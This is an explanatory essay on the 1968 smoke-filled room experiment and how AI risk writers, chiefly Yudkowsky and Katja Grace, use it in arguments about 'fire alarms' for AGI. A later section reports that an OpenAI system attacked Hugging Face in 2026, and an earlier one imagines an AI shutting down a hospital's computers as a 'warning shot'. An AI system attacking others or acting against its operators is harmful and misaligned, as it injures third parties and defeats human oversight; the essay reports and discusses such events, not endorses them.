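# The smoke-filled room experiment in AI risk writing, and where the analogy breaks

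## What the smoke-filled room experiment did and found

The smoke-filled room experiment is a 1968 social psychology study by Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room, and counted how many went to tell someone. Most students who were alone did, while most of those sitting with other people stayed where they were. The study became one of the best-known demonstrations of the *bystander effect*, the finding that a person is less likely to act in an emergency when others are present.

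Writers on the dangers of advanced AI now also use the experiment, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". They use it to help explain why people do not act on the danger of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do about the full range of human intellectual work. How well it explains this depends on the details of what happened in the room in 1968, including who could see whom.

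### The room and the three conditions

For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley invited male students at Columbia University to an interview about life at an urban university. The students were given a preliminary questionnaire in a waiting room. After a few minutes, whitish smoke began to come through a small vent in the wall. By the end there was enough to blur the view across the room and make breathing unpleasant. The session ended when a subject went out to report the smoke or, if he did not, six minutes after he first noticed it.

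The conditions differed only in who waited with the subject. Twenty-four students waited alone. Ten each waited with two confederates, actors posing as subjects, who looked at the smoke briefly, shrugged and went back to their forms. Another 24 waited in eight naive groups of three real subjects, none of whom knew that the smoke was staged.

| Condition | Sample | Reported the smoke | Share | 95% confidence interval |
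|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 24 people | 18 | 75% | 55–88% |
| With two confederates | 10 people | 1 | 10% | 2–40% |
| Naive group | 8 groups | 3 (at least one member) | 38% | 14–69% |

The intervals in the last column are a modern addition, calculated with Wilson's method for proportions. Each gives roughly the range of true rates consistent with the count. They are wide because the samples were tiny. The famous 10% represents a single student, and one more group reporting the smoke would have raised the 38% to 50%.

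### What a group of three should have done

Putting 38% next to 75% understates the result, because the two figures measure different things. The 75% is the chance that one person reports. The 38% is the chance that anyone in a group of three does, and a group has three chances to produce a report. Latané and Darley therefore worked out what the naive groups would have done if each member had behaved as he would have alone. If one person reports with probability *p*, he stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* members of a group stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that they decide independently. The chance that at least one reports is whatever remains:

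1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person in a group of three had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as someone alone, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98.4%. At that rate, nearly all of the eight groups should have reported it, but only three did.

A group of three would report 38% of the time if each member, acting independently, had only about a 14% chance of reporting. That is close to the one in ten who reported beside the confederates.

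The argument depends heavily on this baseline. Comparing the raw figures, 18 of 24 individuals against 3 of 8 groups, with Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small samples) gives a *p*-value of about 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result is much stronger when the groups are compared with the baseline. Even if the true rate for a person alone were only 55%, the bottom of its interval, the formula would predict reports from about 91% of groups, and the chance of three or fewer reports from eight groups would be below one in 3,000.

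The main assumption to check is that the three students in a group decide independently. Differences in boldness between students don't matter, because bold and timid students are assigned to groups at random. A factor shared by a whole session would matter if it kept all three students quiet, as a batch of smoke that happened to look harmless might. If the three always decided alike, the baseline would fall back to 75%, leaving only the weak comparison. That extreme is unlikely because the experimenters produced the smoke the same way each time.

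The confederate condition can be compared with the alone condition without a formula, because each trial in both had only one real subject. The gap between 18 of 24 alone and 1 of 10 with confederates is far too large to be due to chance, even with such small samples. The confederate condition is also the more artificial one, since the actors were told to stay calm whatever happened.

These results show that people reported the smoke less often when they were with others. They don't settle whether the groups were wrong to stay put, which a later reply to the AI writers discusses.

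### What the students said afterwards

In interviews afterwards, students who had reported the smoke were often unsure that there was a fire, but thought the smoke looked odd and that somebody ought to check. Those who had not reported it were also unsure what it was, but said they had rejected the idea of fire. Many had decided it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two, from different groups, suggested it was a truth gas meant to make them fill in the questionnaire honestly.

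Almost all of them also said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room. But those people must have influenced them, since the conditions differed in whether other people were present.

If the students were wrong about that, the rest of their testimony deserves some caution, because a young man who sat through six minutes of smoke had a motive to tell the interviewer he had decided it was harmless. Still, if we take the interviews at face value, the students had talked themselves out of believing the building was on fire, rather than keeping quiet about that belief out of embarrassment.

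### The mechanism

Latané and Darley's explanation has two parts. The first is about how people interpret the smoke. Smoke from a vent is ambiguous, and someone unsure of what he sees looks to others for a clue. But people in public tend to keep a calm face while they work out what is going on, so each student looks up, sees two calm faces, and concludes that the other two see nothing wrong. They conclude the same about him. Psychologists call this mutual misreading *pluralistic ignorance*.

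The second part is the fear of looking foolish or timid in front of others by jumping up over a puff of steam. This holds a person back even if he has not changed his mind about the smoke.

Such a room lacks what philosophers and game theorists call *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Three students might each think "that could be a fire" without knowing that the other two think so, in which case their suspicion is not common knowledge. Saying it aloud would make it common knowledge, and nothing prevented the students in the naive groups from speaking.

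A student who stays silent mainly because he fears looking foolish is still privately worried, whereas one who stays silent mainly because the others seem calm has stopped worrying. The interviews favour the second explanation, subject to the caution already given about how far to trust them. The experiment can't separate the two causes, because every student who could see the others' calm faces could also be seen by them.

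### Diffusion of responsibility, and the study that isolated it

Accounts of the bystander effect often include a third idea, *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could. It may have played some part in the waiting room, where any of the three could have gone for help. Studying it alone requires keeping participants from seeing one another, which the same two psychologists did in a different experiment.

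Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students, most of them women, in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Only one microphone was live at a time. A recorded voice, presented as another participant, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and begging for help until his microphone cut out. Depending on the condition, the subject believed that she was the only listener or that one or four others were listening too. She could not see or hear their reactions, and they could not see her.

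Among participants who thought they were alone with the victim, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were. Average response times rose from 52 seconds to 93 and then 166. Because participants couldn't see whether others stayed calm, Darley and Latané attributed the whole difference to the perceived presence of others. They added that their set-up differed in this way from a fire, where bystanders can react to one another.

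The people who failed to act reacted differently from the silent students in the smoke study. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. They seemed, if anything, more upset than those who had gone for help, and the experimenters judged that they were still torn over whether to act. As in the smoke study, though, the subjects said that the other people had made no difference to what they did.

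Applied to the seizure study, the group formula puts the chance that at least one person goes for help before the fit ends at 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. Each person was less likely to act when there were more listeners, but having more potential helpers roughly made up for this. Help came later in the larger groups, though. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had helped, while nobody in the five-listener condition had. In the smoke study, groups were less likely than lone individuals to have reported the smoke even after six minutes. The two emergencies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, most obviously because smoke threatens the bystander too. But the contrast suggests that seeing other people stay calm discourages action more than just knowing that others are around.

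### How the result has held up

The closest modern counterpart uses a fire alarm instead of smoke. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off an alarm while a subject worked at a dull matching task, either in a real laboratory or in a virtual copy of it. Of 50 subjects alone, 26 walked to the exit, compared with 9 of 50 beside a confederate who ignored the alarm and 38 of 50 beside one who got up and left. The passive confederate had a larger effect in the real laboratory, where the published odds ratios work out to 17 of 25 subjects leaving when alone and 3 of 25 beside the confederate. A companion can therefore make a subject more or less likely to leave, depending on what the companion does. The experiment had no groups of naive subjects, so it supports the earlier result with confederates but doesn't test the one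 from the eight naive groups.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011), the main review of the bystander effect in general, pooled 105 effect sizes from more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation overall. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous, and when the other bystanders were naive subjects instead of passive confederates. The reviewers think danger weakens the effect because people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly as a real one.

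An earlier laboratory study led by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, suggests how large the difference can be. Subjects saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of subjects who were alone went to help, against 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was a large brute, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with someone else went to help. Smoke that might be steam is closer to the first case.

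Surveillance footage of real street conflicts is more encouraging still, though it addresses a different question. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues coded 219 conflicts recorded in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and the odds of that rose with the number of people present. Someone nearly always intervened even though most individuals did not (fewer than four of about sixteen bystanders in an average scene), a pattern the naive groups in the smoke study did not show.

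## How AI risk writing uses the experiment

The smoke study reached AI risk writing through a blog post on psychology. In *Bystander Apathy* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, gave the study's three reporting rates and the two usual explanations, diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance. To explain pluralistic ignorance, he quoted Robert Cialdini, a psychologist and author of the popular book *Influence*, who describes bystanders glancing covertly at one another and seeing only calm faces. Yudkowsky also repeated Cialdini's advice that anyone who needs help from a crowd should point at one person and ask that person.

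Yudkowsky doubted that people in groups stay put mainly to avoid blame, because that wouldn't explain why the students kept sitting in smoke that might have endangered them. He also recalled that people who have heard of the bystander effect become less prone to it, even though they are no more likely to be blamed. He gave no source for this, but if it is true, writers worried about AI have a good reason to retell the experiment.

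Yudkowsky said only a little about embarrassment in the 2009 post. He suggested that nervousness about acting in public might also matter, and said he couldn't recall psychologists discussing shyness in this connection, though the 1968 paper does discuss the fear of looking foolish. One reader commented that people might also be calm about slower dangers, such as the economic crisis and global warming, because everyone around them was carrying on as normal.

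### The argument of the 2017 essay

By 2017 Yudkowsky had moved embarrassment to the centre. His target in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" was the view that work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to, can wait until AGI is visibly close. Set out as steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. When a danger is ambiguous, people in a group hold back from reacting to it, because reacting might make them look foolish.
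2. They mistake this fear of looking foolish for doubt about whether the danger is real.
3. A fire alarm gets people moving because it makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. As evidence of a fire, it is weaker than smoke.
4. Nothing that happens before AGI arrives will do the same for AI.
5. So it is a mistake to wait for such a signal before acting.

Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there had actually been a fire. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of one. If people stayed seated because they doubted there was a fire, an alarm should leave them more hesitant than smoke does, yet they get up and file out when an alarm sounds. He concluded that people hesitate because they are uneasy that others may not share their view of the danger, and that they mistake this unease for doubt about the danger itself. An alarm relieves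 the unease because everyone hears it at once and knows that nobody will look silly for leaving.

He offered readers a way to check this on themselves. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within a certain number of years at 50%, and finds this too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone else on Earth also puts it at 50% and agrees on the right policy for those odds. If acting then feels much easier, even though the odds are the same, uncertainty about the date was not what kept that person from acting.

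This is a good test for embarrassment, but it changes other things as well. When everyone agrees on a policy, other people help carry it out, so each person gives up less and the policy is more likely to work. A researcher with no fear of looking foolish might gladly join a worldwide halt but still refuse to stop alone.

### What rests on the smoke study

The smoke study directly supports only the claim that people react less to an ambiguous danger when they are with others. It doesn't show that embarrassment is the reason.

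The experiment gives some indirect support to the idea that people misread their own motives, because the students seem to have been wrong about how much the others affected them. A defender of the essay can fairly reply that the students might also have been wrong about whether they were afraid. A student could therefore have mistaken embarrassment for doubt, but the experimenters had no measurement that could detect this.

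Yudkowsky's claim about alarms needs separate evidence, because Latané and Darley did not use an alarm. Kinateder and Warren did, and their results fit poorly with his claim. In their real laboratory, where both people could hear the alarm, a confederate who ignored it held people back almost as effectively as the two calm confederates had in the 1968 smoke experiment. The comparison is rough, since leaving a room and reporting smoke are different acts and the studies were almost fifty years apart.

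Yudkowsky could answer that a companion who sits through an alarm shows that leaving isn't acceptable in that room, and that two naive subjects would have left together. Perhaps they would have, but the experiment didn't test pairs of naive subjects. If his answer is right, an alarm works only if the first people to hear it respond, so hearing it together isn't enough.

One reader of the essay proposed instead that people obey alarms because they have practised doing so since childhood. If so, AI researchers could pick some future advance more or less arbitrarily and train themselves to change course when it came. The reader thought this might be pointless, because people should already be working on AI safety.

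### Why AGI would come without an alarm

Yudkowsky based his claim that AGI will have no fire alarm on the history of technology and on how AI researchers made forecasts, not on the smoke study.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that an expert who can't yet see how to do something is apt to say "fifty years" whether the true figure is fifty or two. Such predictions are sometimes right, since people also called flight distant when it was. But if experts are about equally likely to say "fifty years" in both cases, hearing it should hardly change anyone's estimate. People further from the work are even less able to judge the date, because it depends on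 what the leading project knows, and they know less.

Two famous cases aren't enough to estimate how often experts are surprised. That would also require counting the inventors who predicted the date correctly, which Yudkowsky did not attempt.

His evidence about AI researchers is more direct. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50 to 60%. Within months a paper reported results of up to 70%, still below the level in the forecast but much closer to it.

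Yudkowsky also cited a 2017 survey, led by Katja Grace, of 352 people who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences. Those asked about automating every occupation gave it a 50% chance of happening within 121 years, while those asked a similar question about every task gave it a 50% chance within 44 years. He took this as a sign that they were producing numbers for something they couldn't estimate. A reader objected that the first group had already given dates for several particular occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Either way, forecasts that differ by 77 years between two such similar questions are a poor basis for an agreed signal.

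Yudkowsky expected smoke, meaning advances that might mean AGI is near, but he thought people would always be able to argue about it. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess was easier for narrow methods than many had supposed. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, relied on more general techniques, but anyone could still say that Go had turned out to be easy too.

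Finally, he listed what leading scientists had said would convince them that AGI was imminent. They would have to see for themselves how to build it with current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or be very impressed by how smart their AI seemed in conversation. He thought none of this would happen before the end, and that an AI so impressive in conversation would already be AGI.

Yudkowsky was too hasty about conversation as a sign of AGI. Chatbots now talk well enough to impress many people, and one reader asked in a comment on the essay whether ChatGPT was therefore AGI or only seemed smart. People still disagreed about what chatbots' fluency meant. Yudkowsky had predicted such disagreement, although that is a fairly safe prediction about any new technology.

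He argued against waiting with a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers found that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. He added that in the early days of his research institute, people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate next year when that year came. He also held that there was already useful work to do. If there were none, waiting would do little harm.

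The case against waiting therefore doesn't depend on the smoke study. If AGI will give no clear sign, waiting for one is a mistake whether people wait out of embarrassment, honest doubt or habit. The experiment offers one explanation for why people wait, which a reader could reject while accepting everything Yudkowsky says about Wright, Fermi and the silent panel.

### Where the essay departs from the paper

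Yudkowsky writes that the smoke study and other experiments seem to identify pluralistic ignorance as the cause of inaction. In the 1968 paper, this means that other people's calm changes how a student interprets the smoke. Yudkowsky describes people glancing at one another for cues, but a few paragraphs later he attributes their reluctance to the fear of looking foolish in front of others, which is a separate mechanism in the paper. His argument relies on this second mechanism, although he names the first.

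This difference matters most because the two mechanisms call for different remedies. If people are hiding their fear, a public signal that it is acceptable to act should free them to express it, and a private conversation or an anonymous survey should reveal it. If the calm of others has persuaded them that nothing is wrong, permission to leave won't help, because they see no reason to leave. They need better evidence, or to see someone they trust take the danger seriously.

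The essay implies that many people in AI are privately worried and waiting for permission to show it. The paper's account fits equally well if people in the field sincerely aren't worried, because the colleagues they respect don't seem to be. Yudkowsky's advice to individuals holds up in both cases, since other people's calm is poor evidence if they got it from one another.

Changing where the smoke came from makes the hidden-fear reading look stronger than it is. In the actual experiment it came through a vent in the wall, which is also how Grace (2021), who criticises the essay at length, describes it. In the 2009 post it comes from under the door, a detail Yudkowsky may have picked up from Cialdini's book, and the essay repeatedly uses "smoke under the door" as an image for signs of AGI. Smoke under a door suggests a fire in the next room, while vapour from a vent could easily be the air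 conditioning, which is what several students took it for. Their failure to react therefore looks less like suppressing an obvious fear.

The other change is who coughs. In the essay, five of the eight naive groups stay seated even as the smoke makes them cough, whereas Latané and Darley describe the coughing among students who sat with confederates. The smoke was the same in each condition and the counts don't change, but the essay's version makes it harder to believe that the naive groups had honestly decided nothing was wrong.

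The essay also describes the conditions in which students sat alone or with confederates as later variations, when they were part of the same study. This mistake doesn't affect the essay's argument.

### What later writers borrow

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stayed closest to the idea of hidden fear. He began a 2023 post on the mindsets behind disagreements about AI risk with a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In the survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Bensinger thought researchers' public discussion of AGI was wildly inconsistent with such numbers.

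He offered four partial explanations: researchers wait for a fire alarm, treat modest predictions as the cautious ones, assume that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and think about extinction in an abstract, detached way. On the bystander effect, he wrote that people don't want to be the first to express alarm, so they look vaguely calm and wait for someone else to speak. His remedy is to speak plainly, because if many people are quietly worried, one person saying so may be enough to free the rest to speak.

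Bensinger also allowed that one of Yudkowsky's claims might be going out of date. He hoped that worrying aloud would not stay socially risky until the very end, because the field might already be starting to take AGI seriously. He still thought that nobody knew of a coming event that would serve as an alarm, and that there probably wasn't one.

One reader doubted that the survey had uncovered much worry. This reader said that researchers who distrust abstract arguments will write down a probability when asked for one on a form, even if they have no settled belief that matches it. The survey's response rate was also only about 17%. If the reader is right, there is less fear to hide than the 48% suggests, and Bensinger's other three explanations would have to explain more.

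Other writers borrow the idea of imitation. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, argued that people do nothing about AI risk because they see everyone else doing nothing and assume the others have good reasons. This is closer to the 1968 paper than Yudkowsky's essay is, because the inaction of others serves as misleading information. The commenter added that people can now admit they think extinction has a sizable probability without looking crazy, but that nobody dares to argue for the spending or regulation that would match it.

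Another participant replied that the inaction might be informative. Perhaps people see no risk once their own money is at stake, or they see the risk but no way to invest in reducing it. A third brought up threshold models, in which each person acts once enough others have. Suppose that one person in a group of ten will speak up unprompted, a second will speak once one person has, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two others, only the first speaks, although the other eight are exactly as willing as before. A nearly silent group may therefore need only one more speaker for everyone to speak up, which is the situation Bensinger hoped for, but we can't tell from the silence alone whether a group is in that situation.

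AI risk writers have used diffusion of responsibility much less, although the 2009 post listed it as one of the two main causes. Yudkowsky leaves it out of his essay. It appears faintly in Bensinger's description of people waiting for someone else to act. It would apply more naturally to a worried engineer who assumes that the company's safety team is handling the problem, and Cialdini's advice to point at one person might help there.

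### Fire alarms and warning shots

People who discuss AI risk also often speak of a *warning shot*, a harmful but survivable AI event that might prompt people to act. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, defines a fire alarm as an event signalling that AGI may be imminent. A fire alarm concerns what AI can do and, unlike a warning shot, doesn't typically involve damage or misbehaviour. A program that suddenly made major scientific discoveries unaided could be a fire alarm, while one that shut down a hospital's computers before its operators stopped it would be a warning shot.

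In the waiting room, a warning shot would be like a flame coming out of the vent. It would change the mind of a student who had decided that the smoke was steam. An alarm bell would do more for a student who already suspected a fire but was afraid to be the first to stand up. Which would help more with AI risk depends on whether people are unconvinced of the danger or embarrassed to react to it.

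In practice, fire alarms and warning shots overlap. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader suggested two possible fire alarms: talking home robots that people find unsettling, and an "AI Chernobyl" such as an attack on a nuclear power station. The second is plainly a warning shot. The forum post *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as its main example of a warning shot. After Sputnik, the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation had tripled by 1959. But Sputnik displayed a capability and did no damage, and the post credits it with helping Americans grasp the significance of facts they already had, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted an alarm to do. A public disaster could also work in both ways, by giving people new evidence and by letting each of them see that everyone else has it too.

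More recent writing tends to use the language of alarms without mentioning the experiment. *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that the most easily alarmed person always raises an alarm about AI too early, after which others find it hard to raise it again. The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. This problem starts with someone speaking up, unlike the one in the experiment, where people in the waiting room stayed silent.

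In July 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz subtitled an issue of his newsletter, *AI #179 Part 2*, "Hearing The Fire Alarm". It covers the political response after an OpenAI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the subtitle refers to that attack, Mowshowitz was using "fire alarm" for what the explainer would call a warning shot. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, and one of them cited the attack as a reason. Senator Bernie Sanders compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which scientists warn the world about a comet and people ignore them. That is a different failure from the one in the smoke study, where the students kept their concerns to themselves.

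Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Washington at the time to show officials a new model. He told reporters he was open to mandatory testing of models before release. When they asked whether the Hugging Face attack had come up, he answered "not really", which Mowshowitz found odd. The attack was already public but hadn't become the main subject of conversation.

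## The reply that groups raise concern step by step

In 2021 Katja Grace, who had led the survey of researchers that Yudkowsky cited, published *Beyond Fire Alarms*, a long reply to his essay. She said she strongly agreed with about half of it, but not with his account of fire alarms and why it matters that AGI won't have one.

She accepts that people act less on a danger when others are watching. Across a whole society, though, she thinks this slows the growth of concern but doesn't stop it. She thinks people are probably waiting for evidence to build up and discussion to grow more serious, rather than for an alarm. A few brave people help this along by raising the problem early and putting up with looking silly. She admits that this process looks fairly unhealthy and isn't obviously up to the challenge of AI.

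Suppose most people believed the world was flat, and nobody wanted to be the awkward one who disagreed. An event that made its roundness undeniable to everyone at once would help, but Grace says such events don't happen. People could still become much more correct through gradual evidence, argument and a few individuals who risk disagreeing openly. The lack of a "world-is-round alarm" also wouldn't be a good reason to start believing in a round world before the evidence came in.

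### How a group gets worried

Grace says that when something like smoke appears, one person asks in a mildly curious tone whether anyone else can smell something. A second sniffs and says it might be smoke. Someone frowns and gets up to look, and another person mentions the dry grass in the next room. Each person shows a level of concern, the others adjust theirs, and anyone still worried goes to find out more. This repeats until the group settles on whether to worry.

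Embarrassment distorts how people share concern. They often present an early worry as a joke, which saves face but also lets everyone else laugh and drop the subject. Grace once heard a very loud bang while standing in a city square abroad with colleagues. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and moved on to other topics. She suspects that the more worried people relaxed when others answered their jokes only with more jokes. She stayed worried, discreetly looked for news on her phone and messaged a friend. She grants that the episode shows the effect of embarrassment.

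Some experimental evidence supports the idea that one person's reaction frees another to react. In Kinateder and Warren's alarm study, subjects left more often when a companion got up than when they were alone. Grace points to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a subject hears several actors give an obviously wrong answer. In footage of the experiments, when one actor gives the right answer, the subject does too and is friendly towards that actor.

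The naive groups in the smoke study are harder to reconcile with this reply. Those students could have asked each other about the smell, yet Latané and Darley report that only one of the 24 raised the alarm within the first four minutes. If groups normally talk themselves into concern, most of these groups did so too slowly or not at all. Grace could reply that the students were strangers doing a task, and that six minutes is a short time. The study also can't show whether a second student would have followed the first, because the session ended once someone reported the smoke. It tests how hard it is to go first, and Grace also expects people to have trouble at that stage.

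### When escalation stalls

Grace argues that each person who leaves makes leaving easier for the rest. A departure is evidence of a fire, and everyone can see that the others have noticed the departure too. Whether everyone eventually leaves depends on the mix of people in the room. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed such chains in 1978 with the threshold model.

Write F(*n*) for the number of people in the group whose *threshold*, the number of others who must act first, is *n* or lower. If *n* people have left so far, F(*n*) will have left after the next round, and the process stops when F(*n*) = *n*. Here are five groups of ten:

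| Group | Thresholds | Total who have left after each round |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, then nobody else |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, then nobody else |
| D | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| E | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 |

Groups A and B match the earlier example, in which one slightly more timid person stops the chain. A group's average boldness does not predict the outcome. C is bolder on average than A, with an average threshold of 1.8 compared with 4.5, but the chain stops in C because nobody is willing to go second.

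Groups D and E show two ways to get group B out of the room. In D, B's most timid member has decided to leave whatever the others do, which is the role Grace gives to brave individuals. In E, every threshold above zero has fallen by one. An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense could have done this, but so could a modest piece of public evidence. Neither way needs a signal strong enough to free everyone at once, which favours Grace's view.

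But group B will sit there indefinitely if nothing changes, however bad the smoke already is. Her case therefore depends on new evidence or new volunteers continuing to arrive, and she expects the situation, the evidence and the discussion to keep changing until AGI. She reads Yudkowsky as expecting the uncertainty to stay roughly level until the end. If he is right, little would get a stalled group moving again.

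The model accounts for the people who leave but not for those who visibly stay. In the smoke study, a student alone and a student beside two calm actors both saw nobody leaving, so with fixed thresholds they should have behaved alike. But students who were alone reported the smoke far more often, so calm company must raise people's thresholds.

The model also treats leaving as a single large step, whereas Grace's groups move by small ones. Someone who wouldn't leave until two others had left might still ask about a smell unprompted. The question could get group B past its gap, or someone could answer it with a joke, as in the city square, and leave everyone more reluctant than before.

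### What real fire alarms do

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that alarms release people from this kind of paralysis. Grace doubts that they do so reliably. She describes a filmed British rerun of the smoke study in which a smoke alarm also rings. The person who is alone jumps up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stay where they are. Dominic Abrams, the psychologist in the film, told her it was a genuine experiment that his team never wrote up. He recalled that they also tested groups of three real subjects, and that people were always slower when they weren't alone. An unpublished recollection is weak evidence, but it agrees with Kinateder and Warren's result for a passive companion.

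In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and many grew more nervous as they waited. They moved quickly once a person in a high-visibility vest told them to go.

Grace also mentions the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant. Ed Galea, an evacuation expert, has said that diners who had paid for their meals could see smoke and hear the alarms but thought they had time to finish eating. Grace isn't sure how well supported this explanation is, and notes that the alarm may have come too late. She also cites a month's worth of tweets about ignored alarms, though one reader pointed out that some of those alarms may have been drills.

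Grace then asks what an alarm is supposed to make common knowledge. It can't be that there is a fire, since Yudkowsky himself says there hardly ever is one. It can't be a particular small chance of fire either, because few people have any idea what chance an alarm implies. An alarm may not make it common knowledge that leaving is no longer embarrassing, because everybody knows that people sometimes ignore alarms, so someone who hears one can't be sure that the others will think it reasonable to leave.

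This is a good objection to common knowledge in the strict sense, which a single doubt about what others think can undo. It is a weaker objection to a looser version of Yudkowsky's claim. A person can get up without much fear of ridicule if they think most of the others will probably accept it. An alarm could often make people think that, even if it failed in some rooms.

Grace thinks alarms work in several other ways. She guesses that they mostly alert people who haven't noticed a fire, for instance because they are asleep, although she recalls confusing data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake. Alarms also provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgement. If she gets up because she smells smoke, her friends may doubt that she smelled it, but if an alarm is ringing she can point to it.

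Grace has mostly seen people obey fire alarms in schools and student residences, where they leave because an authority requires it and staying would mean an argument with the university police. The noise is also unpleasant. Even the least frightened person has a reason to leave, so leaving isn't a sign of fear. Grace thinks almost any unrelated reason would have the same effect, such as a frail mother who insists on being taken outside, or free beer in the car park.

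Authority also settles how much caution is needed. Shared evidence might persuade everyone to investigate, but someone who privately thinks it is time to jump out of the window still risks looking foolish. If a rule requires everyone to leave the building, nobody has to choose how cautious to be.

Most of these aids come in degrees, and Grace argues that AI already has some of them. In 2021 a worried person could mention a program that wrote code, or a survey of researchers, instead of relying on a private feeling that AI was scary. One reader thought Grace gave the survey too much weight, since giving catastrophe a chance of about 5% isn't the same as agreeing that the risk is serious. The survey would still give people something to point to in conversation, whatever its respondents meant.

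### Dangers that had no alarm

If people could respond to danger only after an alarm, we should find no cases in history where they responded without one. Grace gives several cases that look to her like abundant caution without an alarm.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that chemicals called CFCs were depleting the ozone layer. National bans seem to have followed. That report is the nearest thing to an alarm she found, but it came about because smaller groups were already worried and investigating. She compares this to one person smelling smoke, going to look, finding a fire and coming back to tell the others.

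Concern about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, built up in a similar way. A few scientists worried about particular experiments, and the concern spread until researchers held a conference on the risks at Asilomar in California. Other scientists opposed those raising the concern throughout.

People have called various things an alarm about climate change, including Californian wildfires and Greta Thunberg's speeches. Grace knows of no single event that made concern about the climate respectable, yet in some circles people now find it embarrassing to be unconcerned. Worry about Covid came in waves, with little agreement at any point. The bombing of Hiroshima gave the whole world a natural moment to take nuclear weapons seriously, but Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

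Grace says that she knows some of these cases only slightly, and that the ozone example rests on a quick look at Wikipedia. The cases also became famous because people worried about them, and a danger that nobody dared to mention wouldn't come to mind so easily. They show that groups can become concerned, and sometimes act, without an alarm, but not how often groups fail to do so or whether concern usually comes in time.

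One reader said that Yudkowsky would probably agree that alarms rarely occur by themselves, so showing that they are rare doesn't refute him. He needs only the further claim that their absence is bad. On that question, the reader saw little evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a danger, and cited Covid, the Chernobyl meltdown, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and continuing global warming as evidence that they don't.

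Ozone is a fair answer to the general claim, since countries restricted the chemicals on the strength of a scientific hypothesis. The reader's list is also mixed. Engineers argued against launching Challenger the night before, and their managers overruled them, so that failure can't be blamed on everybody keeping quiet. Global warming is a better example for the reader, because decades of open concern haven't stopped it. But it is also awkward for Yudkowsky, because if people can lose their embarrassment about a danger and still fail to deal with it, an alarm wouldn't have been enough.

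The reader thinks that ways of creating common knowledge take effort to set up, so we shouldn't expect to find one unless someone has made that effort. Grace similarly stresses that people build fire alarms. Someone chose how much smoke should set one off, and someone else taught the occupants what to do when it rings. Yudkowsky was looking for an advance in AI that would work as an alarm, but Grace thinks a change in the social situation is more likely to serve as one. Stephen Hawking's statement that AI was a problem was closer to an alarm than AlphaGo was, because he took responsibility for the judgement and others could cite him.

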